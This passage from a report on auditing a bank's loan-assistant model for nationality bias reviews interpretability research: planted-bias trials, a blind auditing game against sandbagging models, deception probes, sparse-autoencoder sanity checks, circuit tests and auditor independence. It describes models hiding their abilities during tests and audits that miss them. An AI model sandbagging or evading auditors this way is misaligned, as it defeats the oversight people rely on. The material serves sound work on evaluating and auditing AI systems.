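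*Pando* also shows why a trial needs a text-only comparison. If an auditor could have found the planted rule by asking the model, then finding it with a probe is no evidence that the probe was needed.

In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) tested a case even closer to the bank's question. They planted biases in versions of Llama 3.1 8B that answered multiple-choice medical questions. Some favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, some chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and some chose low doses for Asian patients. An AI agent audited 163 of these models, and another model scored the agent's description of the bias from 1 to 5.

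The agent was best at identifying the race bias and worst at identifying the age bias. All three internal tools (honesty steering, sparse autoencoders and a variant of the logit lens) improved on text alone for race, but honesty steering lowered the score for age by 0.21. The text-only agent tended to succeed on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). A vendor that has found planted race bias therefore cannot assume that the same tools will find nationality bias, particularly in an assistant that gives no reasons. The agent also began each audit with ten biased answers from the model, which the bank's vendor wouldn't have.

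### A blind trial with harmless models mixed in

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic also measured false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, and a team of three or four auditors had to decide which were sandbagging, or hiding their true abilities during tests. Two were sandbagging and three were harmless, although some of the harmless ones had odd habits that might look suspicious. A referee enforced the rules and judged the auditors' evidence.

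After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They caught one of the two sandbagging models but also flagged all three harmless ones. They were confident that only one model was fit for deployment, and it was the sandbagging model they had missed. In a second phase, with 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they raised their score to two out of five, one fewer than they would have scored by calling every model harmless.

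Probes for deception correctly identified one of the sandbagging models, but they also gave false alarms, and the auditors did not trust them enough to rely on them. Taylor and colleagues tried other internal methods after the game and found some promising. They warn that a method's success after the answers are known is not strong evidence that it would have worked in the blind trial. A client should apply the same rule to a vendor's explanation of its misses.

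The trial shows that skilled auditors can be confident and wrong, but it is too small to give reliable detection rates. It involved only ten models, including the practice round, and one team of auditors, so Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate those rates. The auditors also faced opponents who were trying to fool them, which is harder than the bank's situation if the assistant's bias arose by accident.

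### Do planted problems resemble real ones?

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by narrow fine-tuning, training a finished model on a small set of examples that are all about that behaviour. This can leave unusually clear traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 models with planted behaviours to those of the original models, and found that the differences revealed the purpose of the training, even on apparently unrelated text. The paper describes these traces as artificially strong compared with those from realistic training on varied data.

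Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a quirk matters. They used seven methods to train 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, the models differed widely in how easily interpretability tools could find the quirk, and the ranking of the training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model.

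Models that acquired the quirk as part of ordinary post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, were often among the hardest to audit. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 10.8% of attempts on these models, compared with averages of 41.1% for all the directly trained models and 16.3% for models that learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers. If biases that arise by accident resemble these harder cases, auditors will detect them less often than tests on narrowly fine-tuned models suggest.

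The tools generally worked best when they could compare the altered model with an unaltered one. A bank that has fine-tuned an open-weight model can make this comparison because the original is published. A vendor auditing a rented model may have no unaltered version, so its detection rate should be measured in trials without one.

Making planted models more realistic is difficult, and researchers disagree about how to do it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. Szablewski and colleagues found that this made quirks harder to find in some cases and easier in others. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in general chat data unless there is another reason to do so, because it made the models' written reasoning less natural. They suggest blending the altered weights with the original ones:

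new weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × altered weights

In one model with an age bias, reducing *q* from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as frequent. Moving towards the original weights also restored much of the medical accuracy that the training had damaged. When *q* was 0.6 or lower, the bias was too weak to count as successfully planted.

Damage from training can also hide a problem. When Wang and colleagues retrained some of the *Pando* models more carefully, the logit lens improved most on the models that had regained the most general ability. In their own medical models, a race bias was easier to detect when medical accuracy was better, but a gender bias was harder to detect when chat quality was better. A realistic test may therefore be harder or easier than an artificial one.

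The main argument for planted behaviours is that the right answer is known. If an auditor misses a natural bias, nobody may ever know to count the miss. Zhong and colleagues add that failure in a simple, controlled setting is informative, because a method that struggles there is unlikely to cope with a real audit. This is a reasonable presumption, though Wang and colleagues' results show that it can be wrong when the test model is damaged. Success in an easy test is much weaker evidence of how a method will perform on harder cases.

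Planted problems may resemble real ones more closely for the bank than for a frontier developer. If the bank's assistant is biased, a likely cause is fine-tuning on loan officers' past decisions. Someone can closely imitate that cause by changing some decisions in the bank's training records and repeating the fine-tuning.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that before the audit the bank thinks there is a 10% chance that its assistant has the problem. The vendor's method detects 60% of such problems and gives a false alarm on 10% of sound models. Out of 1,000 assistants like the bank's, 100 would have the problem and 900 would not. The method would raise an alarm on 60 of the 100 and, wrongly, on 90 of the 900. So the chance that an alarm is correct is

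60 / (60 + 90) = 40%

The other 40 faulty assistants and 810 sound ones would get a clean result, so the chance of a problem after a clean result is

40 / (40 + 810) ≈ 4.7%

A clean result roughly halves the bank's estimate of the probability that the assistant is faulty. An alarm quadruples it, but the assistant is still more likely to be sound than faulty, so the bank should have the finding confirmed before it withdraws the assistant.

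With a detection rate of 20%, the method would find only 20 of the 100 faulty assistants and pass the other 80. A clean result would then lower the bank's estimate of the chance that its assistant is faulty from 10% to 80 / (80 + 810), or about 9.0%.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of a problem after a clean result | Chance of a problem after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 4.7% | 40% |
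| 20% | 10% | 9.0% | 18% |
| 60% | 50% | 8.2% | 12% |

In general, if *p* is the chance of a problem beforehand, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance after a clean result is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

When *d* and *f* are equal, this is *p*, so the bank has learned nothing from the audit. If the starting chance were higher, at 30%, a clean result from the better method would still leave a 16% chance of a problem.

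The two detection rates in the example are realistic, since the best tool in AuditBench reached 58.0% and the average on its hardest models was 22.2%. The 10% false-alarm rate is only an assumption. All these rates apply only to the kinds of problem in the trial. Lie-detecting probes, for example, did much worse on new kinds of lie. If the same vendor repeats the audit and again finds nothing, the bank should not apply the formula a second time, because a method that missed a problem once will probably miss it again.

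### The trial a client can demand

Before relying on a clean result, the bank can ask the vendor to take a blind trial. The bank appoints a scorer with no stake in the vendor's success, such as a university laboratory or another audit firm. The scorer makes copies of the bank's assistant and plants a nationality bias in about half of them, chosen at random. It fine-tunes the others on harmless data so that the vendor can't pass by detecting which copies were retrained. Taylor and colleagues included harmless models with odd habits partly for this reason.

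The scorer then tests the copies on pairs of applications that differ only in nationality, to confirm that the biased copies treat the two applications differently and the others don't. The biases should vary in strength, because a method that finds a bias affecting half of all recommendations may miss one that affects 1%, which would still break the bank's limit of 0.5%. The scorer should also plant the biases in different ways, because the method of planting substantially changed the results in AuditBench and in Szablewski and colleagues' trials.

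The vendor receives the copies without knowing how many are biased. It works with the access, staff hours and tools it will have in the real audit, and gives one verdict on each copy, with its confidence and evidence. Allowing ten guesses per model, as in AuditBench, would give a higher detection rate than the bank can expect from the real audit. A second team should examine the same copies using text alone. If that team does as well as the vendor, the bank may not need to pay for internal access.

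The scorer should grade the vendor's evidence as well as its verdict. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, had a language model write 60 reports on policy passages using internal evidence that belonged to other passages. Reviewers rated 39 of the reports as largely correct even though those reports seriously misused the evidence, and only 3 of the 39 warned that it was weak. The scorer could run a similar test by giving the vendor some activations from the wrong copy and seeing whether it notices.

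Testing more copies makes the measured rates more precise. With 20 biased and 20 unbiased copies, a vendor that caught 12 of the biased ones and raised 2 false alarms would have the same 60% detection rate and 10% false alarm rate as in the example. But the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 36% to 81% for detection and from 1% to 32% for false alarms. If the true detection rate were at the bottom of its interval and the true false alarm rate at the top, a clean result would leave more than a 9% chance of a problem. With 100 copies of each kind and the same measured rates, the same worst-case calculation would give about 6%.

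Making the copies costs little. Tripathy and Buckmann planted a consistent mortgage bias for less than a dollar of computing. The main expense is the vendor's time. Taylor and colleagues' auditors spent an average of 32 person-hours on each model in the first phase, and at that pace 40 copies would take 1,280 hours. A vendor whose method is mostly automatic could work much faster. Otherwise, several clients could share the cost of one trial on a common open-weight model, though the rates may not fully apply to each client's assistant. The bank will need such a model anyway if it rents its assistant and the provider refuses to make altered copies. The vendor should repeat the trial whenever it substantially changes its method, using new copies because it will already know the answers for the old ones.

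## Testing whether an explanation of the model's internals is true

Suppose the vendor does well in its blind trial, audits the loan assistant and reports that one sparse-autoencoder feature, labelled "foreign passport", drives loan refusals. The vendor's detection rate measures how often it spots a biased model, not whether its explanation of this one is correct. If the explanation is wrong, the bank may suppress a harmless feature and return the assistant to service with the bias still in place.

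### Seven grades of evidence

The table ranks the kinds of evidence a vendor might offer for this claim, from weakest to strongest, and lists a decision each kind could support. The ranking is this report's own synthesis, not an established standard.

| Grade | Evidence | Decision it could support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The feature has a readable label | Which feature to test next |
| 2 | The feature is strong on refused applications that the vendor chose | Whether to pay for a proper test |
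| 3 | The correlation holds on files the vendor had not used | Using the feature to pick files for human review |
| 4 | Changing the feature changes recommendations | Trying a fix on a test copy |
| 5 | The effect is larger than that of random components, and simpler methods do not explain it as well | Telling the board that this feature contributes to refusals |
| 6 | The explanation correctly predicts behaviour on new kinds of application | Changing the assistant that applicants use |
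| 7 | Another team reaches the same result independently | Letting a supervisor or insurer rely on the explanation |

A feature's label is a guess, and hand-picked examples can make a coincidence look like a rule. A correlation on new files is more convincing, but it does not show that the feature causes the model's behavior. Intervening on the feature tests this, and intervening on random components shows whether the effect is specific to that feature. Predicting the model's behavior on new kinds of application tests whether the explanation holds beyond the cases that suggested it. A second team may catch mistakes that the first keeps repeating.

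These grades apply only to the explanation of a harm and not to whether the harm exists. If paired applications show that nationality changes recommendations, the bank can withdraw the assistant the same day without knowing which feature is responsible. The bank needs the higher grades for decisions that depend on the cause, such as removing one feature and declaring the problem solved.

### Working through a patching result

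Activation patching supplies much of the evidence at grade 4. Take a matched pair of applications, and let the answer margin be the score for "approve" minus the score for "refuse". The margin is 3 on the clean run, with the domestic applicant, and −1 on the corrupted run, with the foreign one. When the vendor patches one component, the margin rises to 1. The share of the gap that the patch closes is

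recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 2/4 = 50%

Recoveries need not add up to 100%, since several components may carry the same information and each may close half the gap or more. Closing half the gap therefore does not mean that this component carries half the effect of nationality.

The result also needs a control. Suppose the vendor patches 99 other components of the same size, chosen at random, and 30 of them also recover 50% or more. The chance of doing this well by luck is then about

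*p* = (1 + 30) / (1 + 99) = 31%

and the finding collapses, because nearly a third of random components do just as well. If none of the 99 had reached 50%, *p* would be 1% and the finding would stand. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives this formula for comparing a trained network with randomised ones, and it works in the same way for random components. Adding 1 to the top and bottom keeps the rate of false findings within the chosen threshold. With only 20 controls, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or 4.8%, so a single match would be enough to miss a 5% threshold.

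The choice of score matters too. If "approve" and "refuse" are the only possible answers, margins of 3, −1 and 1 correspond to approval probabilities of 95%, 27% and 73%. Measured in probabilities, the same patch recovers

(73 − 27) / (95 − 27) ≈ 68%

and not 50%. Lan and colleagues warn that switching between such scores can change which components rank as most important. They also warn that an unnatural corrupted input can push a model into internal states that it would not normally reach. The vendor should therefore choose its score before it starts, and use several real nationalities instead of a blank or a nonsense word.

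Yoo ran a controlled patching test on Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, with two sets of forced-choice questions. One set was about whether a rule obliges or merely permits, and the other was about who holds authority. On the first set, patches at the final token recovered an average of 19.7% at layer 7 and 14.3% at layer 8, against a threshold of 9.35%, but the 95% intervals began at about 3% and 2%, so the true recoveries could be below the threshold. No region passed on the second set. A patch at layer 10 passed when Yoo swapped the order of the answers, but none passed when he changed the wording of the prompt. He concludes that the patches had detected a narrow signal close to where the model gives its answer. The bank's vendor could easily get a similar result from one version of the application form and mistake it for a general explanation of refusals.

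### Fifty false hits in a thousand features

A vendor with a sparse autoencoder rarely tests just one feature. Suppose it tests 1,000 features for a link with refusals, none of them has one, and it counts any result with *p* below 5% as a hit. It should expect

1,000 × 0.05 = 50

false hits. Some of the 50 will probably have labels that sound relevant to lending, and a report that shows only those will look convincing. One autoencoder that researchers trained on Gemma 2 2B had 73,728 features, which would yield nearly 3,700 false hits at the same threshold.

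Neuroscientists have made this mistake. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found parts of the salmon's brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of places it tested.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 1,000 features, the threshold becomes

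0.05 / 1,000 = 0.005%

and the chance of even one false hit stays at or below 5%. The correction is strict, so the vendor may miss real but weak effects. It also needs far more controls, because with *B* random comparisons the smallest possible *p* is 1/(*B* + 1), and reaching 0.005% takes at least 19,999 of them.

Splitting the bank's files in two needs less computation. The vendor searches all 1,000 features on the first half, then tests perhaps 50 of them on the second, where the corrected threshold is 0.05/50, or 0.1%. Reaching that threshold takes only 999 random comparisons for each feature. The vendor must not look at the second half until it has fixed its list of features.

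Each combination of layer, score and prompt wording that a vendor tries also counts as a test. A vendor that tries 48 layers with three scores has run 144 tests, even if it reports only one. The bank should ask for a log of everything the vendor tried, including what it abandoned.

### What the tools find in networks that have learned nothing

If a tool gives similar results on a trained network and one with random weights, those results are poor evidence of what the trained network learned, because the random network has learned nothing.

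Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on sparse autoencoders for Pythia, a family of open language models, using sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the trained models, on the same models before training, and on copies whose weights were replaced with random numbers. For 100 features from each autoencoder, another language model wrote a description and then used it to judge which highlighted words really activated the feature. In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for random models as for trained ones. The descriptions worked little better than chance in a control where the researchers fed the model fresh noise in place of each word.

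The features themselves did differ. In the random models, they tended to respond to one word or a few, and they did not become more complex in later layers as they did in the trained models. The scores also distinguished trained from random models better for the smallest models. Given these differences, the experiment does not show that autoencoders find nothing real. It does show that a good label score is weak evidence, because a feature that responds strongly to the word "passport" could appear in a network that has never learned what a passport is.

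Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and handicapped the autoencoder. One version had random feature directions that could not change during training, and another could move them only slightly. In a third, the weights that determine which texts activate each feature stayed random. The scores hardly suffered:

| Measure | Fully trained | Handicapped |
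|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions match features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well single features identify known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How precisely features can edit the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Share of variation in activations reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The handicapped versions still learned something, because only part of each was random. But the usual scores cannot show that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

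Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, so they knew which features an autoencoder should recover. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they reproduced 71% of the variation in the activations. The best design recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common. For the bank, this suggests that an autoencoder could miss a signal that affects only a small group, such as applicants with refugee travel documents.

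The features an autoencoder finds can also depend on its random starting values. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in those values. In one test on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per autoencoder, only 30% of the features were shared between autoencoders. The vendor could train its autoencoder several times with different starting values and check whether the "foreign passport" feature appears again.

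### Whether a simpler method does as well

An autoencoder takes work to train and interpret, so it should do something that a plain probe on the raw activations cannot. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 in which autoencoders underperformed on practical tasks or generalised poorly. The bank can ask for a comparison between a probe on the autoencoder's features and a probe on the raw activations, using the same training and held-out files for both. If the plain probe does as well, the autoencoder has not made detection more accurate. It may still have been worth training if it revealed a proxy that nobody had thought to label.

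Probes also need to be tested on copies of the model with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes probes that used the internal activations of BERT, an older language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. On 1,000 sentences, the probes did much better than chance at every layer. But they didn't do significantly better at any layer than probes on the same layer of 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better on BERT than on the random copies only at the middle layers.

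This is probably because the words of a review already indicate its tone, and enough of that information survives the random layers. A probe could likewise detect nationality from a random network if the application form states it. Comparing a probe's accuracy with 50% therefore exaggerates what the model has learned, and its margin over probes trained on the random copies is a fairer measure.

However, a probe's failure to beat the random copies does not rule out the concern. An assistant could read nationality directly from the form and refuse people because of it, without any complex processing.

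### Several explanations can fit equally well

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that separate features do not show how components work together, so a more ambitious vendor may describe a whole circuit. A circuit for refusals might run from a component that detects a foreign passport, through one that estimates risk, to the final answer. The vendor would normally test it by disabling the rest of the model and checking that the assistant still makes the same recommendations.

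Many circuits can pass that test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, a rule that gives "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is "yes". The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could check every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations per circuit in terms of simple logical steps. They also took two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm.

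Larger networks generally had more explanations. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks trained on several rules at once had fewer interpretations, at least up to four rules. The researchers also trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in just its last few layers. All of these networks are much smaller and simpler than a language model. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might disappear at larger scales, but argue that someone would have to demonstrate this.

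A simple case, adapted from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, shows how this could mislead the bank. Suppose components A and B both switch on when an applicant has a foreign passport, and the assistant recommends refusal if either is on. A circuit with either component alone reproduces every recommendation. One vendor could therefore attribute the refusals to A and another to B, and both explanations would get perfect scores. If the bank then disables A, the assistant still recommends refusing the same applicants because of B.

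The vendor can test the competing explanations by switching A and B on separately. If it switches A on in a domestic application, the assistant refuses, which the explanation with only B cannot predict. Switching B on rules out the explanation with only A, leaving only the circuit with both. Preferring the smallest circuit would not settle the question, because A and B are equally small. In a large model, a backup component may work only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which experiment will reveal it. A vendor that cannot tell two explanations apart should report both.

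### Testing circuits against random ones

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turns the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests. In the paper's ideal case, a circuit does the task as well as the whole model, the model cannot do the task without it, and it contains no unnecessary connections. The paper applies a test for each property to six circuits from earlier research. Programmers had built two into their models by hand, so the right answer was known. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models.

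| Circuit | Task | As good as the model | Model fails without it | Nothing unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hard-coded circuits | Reverse a sequence; calculate a proportion | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Predict the next variable name in a description of code | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Work out who received something | Fail | Fail | Fail |
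| Greater-than | Give a war an end date later than its start | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The induction and docstring circuits came from toy models. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits, which failed every test, came from GPT-2 small, the model in the set closest to a real language model. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the indirect-object circuit and 50% from the greater-than circuit without much effect on how well either circuit matched the model.

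These two circuits still matched the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits nine-tenths the size of the whole model. A vendor's circuit could likewise capture much of the mechanism but include connections that do nothing or omit some that matter. Such a circuit might be good enough to guide further tests, but not to support the claim that it fully explains refusals.

Shi and colleagues also found a flaw in the popular check of disabling a circuit and measuring how far performance falls. With one common method of disabling components, removing the greater-than or indirect-object circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. The check was partly measuring the effect of the replacement activations, so a large fall in performance is not enough evidence by itself. The first two tests also have a weakness, because a circuit passes them when the data fail to reveal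 a difference, which is more likely when the sample is small or noisy. A vendor should say how large a difference its test could have detected.

### The dispute over group operations

Replication does not always settle whether an explanation is true, as a dispute about a very small network shows. The network has only one hidden layer and learned to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a fixed number of items. Five items have 120 permutations, and carrying out one after another always gives the same result as a single permutation. The network receives two permutations and has to name the one that results. Mathematicians completely understand this task, which is called a "group operation".

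In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai and colleagues (2023) concluded that the network uses representations and has in effect learned to multiply matrices, or grids of numbers. A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation, so that multiplying the matrices for two permutations gives the matrix for the combined permutation.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same set-up and reached what they call "completely different conclusions". They noticed that nearly every neuron took only a few distinct values, which corresponded to cosets. These are families of related permutations, such as all those that put item 5 first. A neuron's two inputs cancel out when the combined permutation belongs to a particular family. Other neurons do the same for other families, and together they leave only one possible answer. The researchers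 tested this account with causal experiments, but still wrote that it is "incredibly difficult" to do such research and be confident in the conclusions.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found a structure that both teams had missed. The network does contain the matrices, which work by shuffling a small, fixed set of learned vectors (lists of numbers). This connects the matrices with the families of permutations, so each earlier account was partly right.

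Wu and colleagues also proposed a way to settle such disputes. They turned each explanation into a computer program that uses it to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. Trying all 14,400 pairs of permutations would give the exact accuracy, so an explanation is useful only if it gives a good guarantee with less computation. The program can't assume the explanation is correct, so it must also prove a limit on how far the real network departs from it. Their own explanation gave a guarantee three times faster than trying every pair, and it proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. They could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone.

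This is unusually strong evidence, but 55% of the networks lack such a high guarantee. Wu and colleagues also wrote the programs themselves, and someone else might derive higher guarantees from the earlier explanations. Nobody has shown that the method could work for a loan assistant, whose correct answers have no short mathematical definition.

The bank can still use the idea behind it and compare explanations by how well they predict. Before the second team begins, both teams could write down what they expect to happen to 200 new applications if someone removes the passport line, changes the university or switches the feature off. The bank then makes the changes and counts each team's correct predictions. It should also test a simple rule, such as "only borderline cases will change", because an explanation that predicts no better than the rule does not qualify for grade 6. Repeating the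 original team's analysis would not have resolved the group-operations dispute, since both teams had found real patterns in the same kind of network.

### A proposal for auditing interpretability itself

Lan and colleagues use this dispute to argue that interpretability research needs its own auditing system. Peer reviewers had accepted both conflicting papers, and a reader would have had no way to choose between them until the third paper appeared. Lan and colleagues propose a system with three parts.

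Researchers would share replications, criticisms, negative results and partial findings on a public platform, where others could respond at any time. Much of this discussion already takes place in forum posts, chat servers and private messages, where it is hard to find and easy to lose. The community would turn the lessons into guidelines that stay open to revision. An auditing system would also record which experiments, assumptions and earlier claims each new claim depends on.

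The bank could use that record to see which conclusions to withdraw if the autoencoder later turns out to be faulty. The claim that "foreign passport" drives refusals would be one of them, because it depends on the autoencoder as well as the label, the patching results and the choice of test applications. A finding that the assistant treats paired applications differently would still hold, because it doesn't depend on the autoencoder.

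Lan and colleagues cite precedents in other fields, such as the GRADE framework, which medical researchers use to rate the certainty of evidence. They want the guidelines to set minimum requirements, not to be treated as proof of quality, since a study could pass a checklist and still be wrong. They also say nobody should rely on the system until people have tested it in practice.

It is only a proposal, and six of the paper's seven authors list an affiliation with Martian, a vendor. A vendor gains if buyers trust interpretability, and it may favour guidelines that suit its tools. An open platform offers some protection, because rivals and academics could challenge a guideline in public. It would help less with commercial audits, whose models and data are usually confidential. A client could apply the guidelines in private, but outsiders could not check the result.

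### When a useful explanation is enough

Some researchers think these requirements are too strict. On the pragmatic view, which Méloux and colleagues describe alongside their own results, an explanation need not be the only correct one if it helps people predict or control the model. Paulo and Belrose take a similar view of autoencoders, describing their features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a list of what the model truly uses.

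The bank could have good reason to agree. Suppose its staff can recheck 200 refusals a week. They find 4 wrongful refusals if they pick files at random, and 12 if they pick the files on which the "foreign passport" feature is strongest. Eight more applicants a week then get a fair decision, even if the feature's label is wrong and it plays no part in causing the refusals, and insisting on grade 7 before using the feature would not help them.

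*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts the pragmatic view, but adds that a test of usefulness needs controls and a measure of uncertainty. In the example, the bank should also try a keyword search for "passport". If the search finds 11 wrongful refusals, the feature's advantage may be luck, and several weeks of results would show whether it is real. The search is also cheaper and easier to explain.

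Evidence that the feature is useful also applies only to the decision the bank measured. If the feature helps pick files for review, that does not show that switching it off would make the assistant fair. For a monitor, the bank can accept an imperfect explanation and keep measuring the results. The vendor needs more than evidence of usefulness to sign a conclusion that the feature causes refusals, because that conclusion is about cause and other people will act on it.

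## Judging the auditor's independence

Every test described so far depends on the vendor running it properly and reporting the result. A vendor that hopes for more work from the bank may have a reason not to. Without lying, it can stop searching a little early or dismiss a doubtful result as noise. A supervisor who reads the report will not see that choice, but can find out what the vendor stood to gain.

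### Ties to check before signing

The most obvious tie between an auditor and its client is money. If the bank owns its assistant, it can interview several vendors and hire the one that sounds most lenient. Brundage and colleagues think that payment should never depend on an audit's result, but add that this isn't enough, because the vendor may still expect a favourable report to bring the next contract. Rules in other fields also typically treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A vendor that earns $2 million a year and charges the bank $250,000 gets 12.5% of its income from one client, which is over the lower limit but not the higher one. There are so few frontier developers that their auditors may struggle to stay under either limit, though it would be easier for a vendor that also audits banks and hospitals.

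Investment can tie an auditor to a developer, just as fees can. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* names Anthropic as an investor. Anthropic gains if Goodfire does well, and Goodfire has a reason not to embarrass Anthropic. This matters to the bank if it rents one of Anthropic's models and wants Goodfire to audit it. The investment also complicates Goodfire's work as an assessor at OpenAI, because a harsh report would help one of Goodfire's investors against a rival, while a mild one might win Goodfire more work from OpenAI. None of this shows that Goodfire's findings are biased, but a relying party should know about it.

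An auditor's staff may have personal ties to the company being audited. Goodfire, for example, recruited its team from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. People who have built frontier models know where to look for faults, but they may still own shares in their former employer. Most of these developers are private, so former employees can't simply sell their shares before an audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Auditors may also hope to be hired by the company, which a register of past jobs would not show.

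An unpaid auditor can still depend on the owner for access. Developers volunteer for outside evaluation, and an evaluator that publishes damaging findings may not get to test the next model. METR took no fee for its investigation at OpenAI but admitted that concern about future invitations had influenced its drafting. A vendor that audits rented models for many banks would depend heavily on the same few providers, even if none of them paid it.

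The last tie is technical. Vendors increasingly use AI agents to plan experiments and interpret results. An agent built on the same family of models as the loan assistant may overlook the same things, even if the vendor has no financial interest in the outcome.

Before signing a contract, the bank should ask the vendor to declare all of these ties in writing. The declaration should cover the vendor's investors, its access agreements, the AI models it uses in its work, and its sales to the bank and the model owner over the past few years. It should also cover the audit team's former employers and shareholdings.

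### When the auditor also sells the repair

Enron, an American energy company, is the standard warning about auditors who sell other services to their clients. In 2000, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Enron filed for bankruptcy the next year after admitting that it had overstated its profits for several years, and Andersen collapsed in 2002.

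Andersen charged Enron $25 million for the audit and slightly more for other work. That other work roughly doubled the income Andersen could lose by offending Enron's managers, who could take the work away and whose accounts Andersen was checking. This does not prove that consulting caused the failure, since the audit fee alone was a strong reason to keep the client happy.

An interpretability vendor that also sells repairs has more complicated incentives. Suppose it charges $150,000 for an audit and $1 million to fix what it finds. Before the repair, it earns more from clients whose models seem faulty, so it has a reason to exaggerate the faults. Afterwards, it has to judge its own work, so it has a reason to declare the problem solved. The bank could therefore receive unreliable reports both before and after the repair.

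Brundage and colleagues recommend a strict boundary between auditing and consulting, which financial auditors in the US already have to observe. The bank can set a similar boundary by barring the vendor from bidding for the repair, or by hiring another firm to audit the repaired assistant. The second option is cheaper if only one vendor understands the model well enough to fix it. But it still leaves the vendor with a reason to exaggerate in the first report, so the bank should also have someone else repeat the main test before paying for a repair.

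### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on how such ties affect auditors comes from a two-year randomised trial in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories there with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

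The system already had safeguards. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certification. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. At the lower price, some auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported.

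The trial covered 473 factories, and the researchers assigned about half of them at random to a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
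4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also sent engineers to some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. There, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit, and many were only just below it, where they would attract less attention than a suspiciously clean result. Under the new system, the share of false readings fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The factories' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties.

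Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore probably came from the incentives and not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

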